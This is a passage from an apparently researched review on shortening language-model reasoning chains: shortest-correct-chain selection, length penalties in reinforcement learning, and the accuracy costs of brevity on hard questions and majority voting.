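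On MMLU-CF, a broad multiple-choice test outside the training data, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens but scored 36.4%, compared with 40.2% for STaR. The smaller model scored slightly higher than its STaR counterpart.

When Munkhbat and colleagues ran the method on their five models, it cut length by 15% on GSM8K and 9% on MATH, about the same as choosing the shortest of 16 chains. This simpler rule may therefore provide most of the benefit when a program can check the answers.

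### Models that already write long chains

The same selection rule works on reasoning models, which have more text to cut. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes sampling eight responses per question and fine-tuning on the shortest correct one. The team also used these responses in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. The shortest correct response was the preferred one, and even a correct response could be used as the rejected one if it was more than 1.5 times as long.

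Lucky guesses are a particular problem when training on the shortest correct chains, because a guess with no reasoning may well be the shortest. Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from its reinforcement learning data because models could reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Guessing might help explain why training on the shortest correct chains lowered accuracy in the HSIR experiment on multiple-choice medical questions.

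In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared training on the shortest correct chain for each problem with training on a random correct one. They first taught Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason at low, medium or high effort, using 1,300 problems with three solutions each from QwQ-32B-Preview. The resulting model attempted 50,000 more problems once at each effort level. They then trained the original Qwen model on either the shortest or the random correct chains from these attempts.

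| Training chains | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correct | 95.0% | 938 | 90.2% | 2,670 | 39.3% | 7,691 |
| Shortest correct | 95.8% | 412 | 91.5% | 1,883 | 43.3% | 7,260 |
| Shortest correct, second round | 95.5% | 366 | 90.8% | 1,701 | 44.0% | 6,612 |

Choosing the shortest chain reduced output by 56% on grade-school problems, 29% on MATH and 6% on AIME, and accuracy was slightly higher on all three. The second round shortened output by about another 10% but did not consistently improve accuracy. Using DPO for that round gave similar lengths and slightly better accuracy, including 46.0% on AIME.

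Shorter chains may also contain fewer mistakes. In a sample of 100 problems from the first stage, Yang and colleagues found more mistaken attempts in the longer solutions, even though every solution ended with the right answer. The gain in accuracy might therefore come from training on fewer mistakes rather than from brevity.

### Length control in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers can adjust the reward to favor shorter responses. Kimi Team gives the shortest response in a group a bonus of 0.5 and the longest a penalty of 0.5, with the others in between. Wrong responses can receive a penalty but not a bonus. Because the penalty could slow learning early on, the team trained without it at first.

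*ShorterBetter*, by Yi and colleagues, aims at a specific length instead:

reward = α · (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β · |length − target|

The target is the length of the shortest correct output in the group, or the group's average length if every output is wrong. With the larger model's settings, α = 2 and β = 0.001, a correct output 2,000 tokens longer than the target gets the same reward as a wrong output of exactly the target length.

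Such strong pressure works only if the target is well chosen. Training collapsed in the run described earlier, where correctness played no part. It also collapsed when Yi and colleagues kept the reward for right answers and changed only one detail, using the shortest output as the target when every output was wrong. That change rewards short outputs on questions the model can't yet solve. When they removed the reward for right answers and kept the original target, accuracy swung widely but training didn't collapse.

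Average results hide losses on some tests. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.7% to 53.3% on AIME but lowered it from 68.3% to 63.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, where output shrank by 75%. The AIME gain amounts to a handful of problems, each attempted once. Some of it may come from fewer truncated answers, since the original model averaged more than 11,000 tokens on AIME under a 16,000-token cap.

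Group filtering controls length by selecting which outputs the model trains on. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) sample up to 24 outputs per question, keep at most eight of the shortest and apply GRPO only to those. The starting model, Phi-4-reasoning, already produced long chains, and ordinary GRPO made them longer even though the reward penalized long correct answers.

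Filtering outputs by length reportedly removed 46% to 71% of the tokens that GRPO added, while maintaining accuracy. On AIME 2025, GRPO raised the average length from 10,900 tokens to 14,800. Removing 46% of that increase leaves about 13,000 tokens, which is 12% below GRPO's length but still above the original model's. Ranking outputs by reward per token instead of length removed 71% to 85% of the added tokens.

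### When shortening starts to cost accuracy

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many copies of three small models with penalties of different kinds and strengths. They tried to include group filtering but could not reproduce its reduction in length.

In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. With a moderate length penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with outputs of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it scored 19.5% and its outputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. The unpenalized version of Qwen3-1.7B matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one. The best penalty strength varied between methods and models, so there is no standard amount by which chains can be shortened without losing accuracy.

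How much accuracy a model loses from shortening also depends on how people use it. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers per problem and found that the most common answer kept getting more accurate as chains grew longer, even where the accuracy of a single answer had stopped rising.

Longer chains can make single answers less accurate while making a vote among many answers more accurate. In an invented example, a model using medium-length chains is right 90% of the time on one problem and 30% on another, where a particular wrong answer is more common. With longer chains, it is right 70% of the time on the first and 45% on the second, where the right answer is now the most common. The average accuracy of a single answer falls from 60% to 57.5%, but a vote gets both problems right instead of only the first. A length penalty tuned for single answers could therefore make a system that takes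 a vote less accurate.

### Does pressure for brevity remove useful checking?

The main objection to training for brevity is that selecting short chains will tend to make the model recheck its work less, even on harder questions where rechecking could correct a wrong answer.

Models trained for brevity do check less. Yi and colleagues had a language model label the sentences in chains for MATH problems. After training, the share of text spent on verification and self-correction fell by 14.1 percentage points, while the share of redundant or trivial remarks fell by only 4.8 points. Much of that checking was probably unnecessary on most of their mathematics tests, since accuracy on those tests didn't fall.

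Results on hard questions support the objection more strongly. With a high token cap, Concise-9B solved fewer hard problems than the original model. The short-chain version of Kimi k1.5 scored 94.6% on MATH-500, close to the long-chain version's 96.2%, but on AIME it scored only 60.8%, compared with 77.5% for the long-chain version. Kimi Team combined several training methods, so this gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

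Length pressure can also stop a model from learning from hard questions. If a question needs 5,000 tokens and outputs over 4,000 earn no reward, every attempt fails and GRPO gets no training signal. *DLER* (2025) reports this problem with a simple penalty that gave no reward to outputs over the limit. The model settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, because easy questions it could already solve dominated training. Dropping questions whose outputs all succeeded or all failed made training more balanced and let the model use more of the limit.

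The timing of a brevity reward also matters. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, combined one with a reward for correct chains in which the model's uncertainty about the next token drops sharply. Average accuracy was 62.6% when they applied both from the start and 68.4% when the brevity reward came second. Early in training, the two rewards pushed the weights in largely opposing directions, but this conflict nearly disappeared after the first phase. Jiang and colleagues argue that early pressure for brevity removes exploratory text before the model has learned to use it. However, they measured the conflict with their uncertainty reward, so an ordinary reward for right answers might not conflict with brevity in the same way.

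Several methods therefore favor short outputs less strongly on hard questions. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a large length penalty for simple problems and a minimal one for complex problems. A version of group filtering by Shrivastava and colleagues keeps four of 16 outputs for easy questions and eight for hard ones, so it is less likely to discard the only correct answer to a hard question for being long.

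The results from Yang and colleagues are the best evidence against a strong form of the objection. Choosing the shortest correct chain did not lower accuracy even on AIME, though it also barely shortened the output there. When a question needs a long chain, there is no short correct one to select, so this rule does not push the model toward chains that are too short, as a fixed length penalty can.

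### What shortening reveals about the original length

If a model can write 30% less and score the same, its usual chains were longer than they needed to be for that score on those tests. But 30% of each original chain wasn't necessarily padding, because training can also teach a model to reach the answer in fewer steps, as it partly did for Concise-9B. In reinforcement learning, the reward for right answers may also improve the model and hide any accuracy lost by shortening the chains. A fair test compares the model with a second copy trained with the same reward but no length penalty, as Nohara and colleagues did.

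Successful shortening does not show that answer filtering caused the extra length, because the models in the study by Munkhbat and colleagues were wordy before their self-training began. To test whether filtering adds padding, researchers could shorten a model's chains as far as possible without reducing accuracy, both before and after several rounds of ordinary answer-filtered self-training. If the later version could lose a larger share of its text, the rounds probably added padding.
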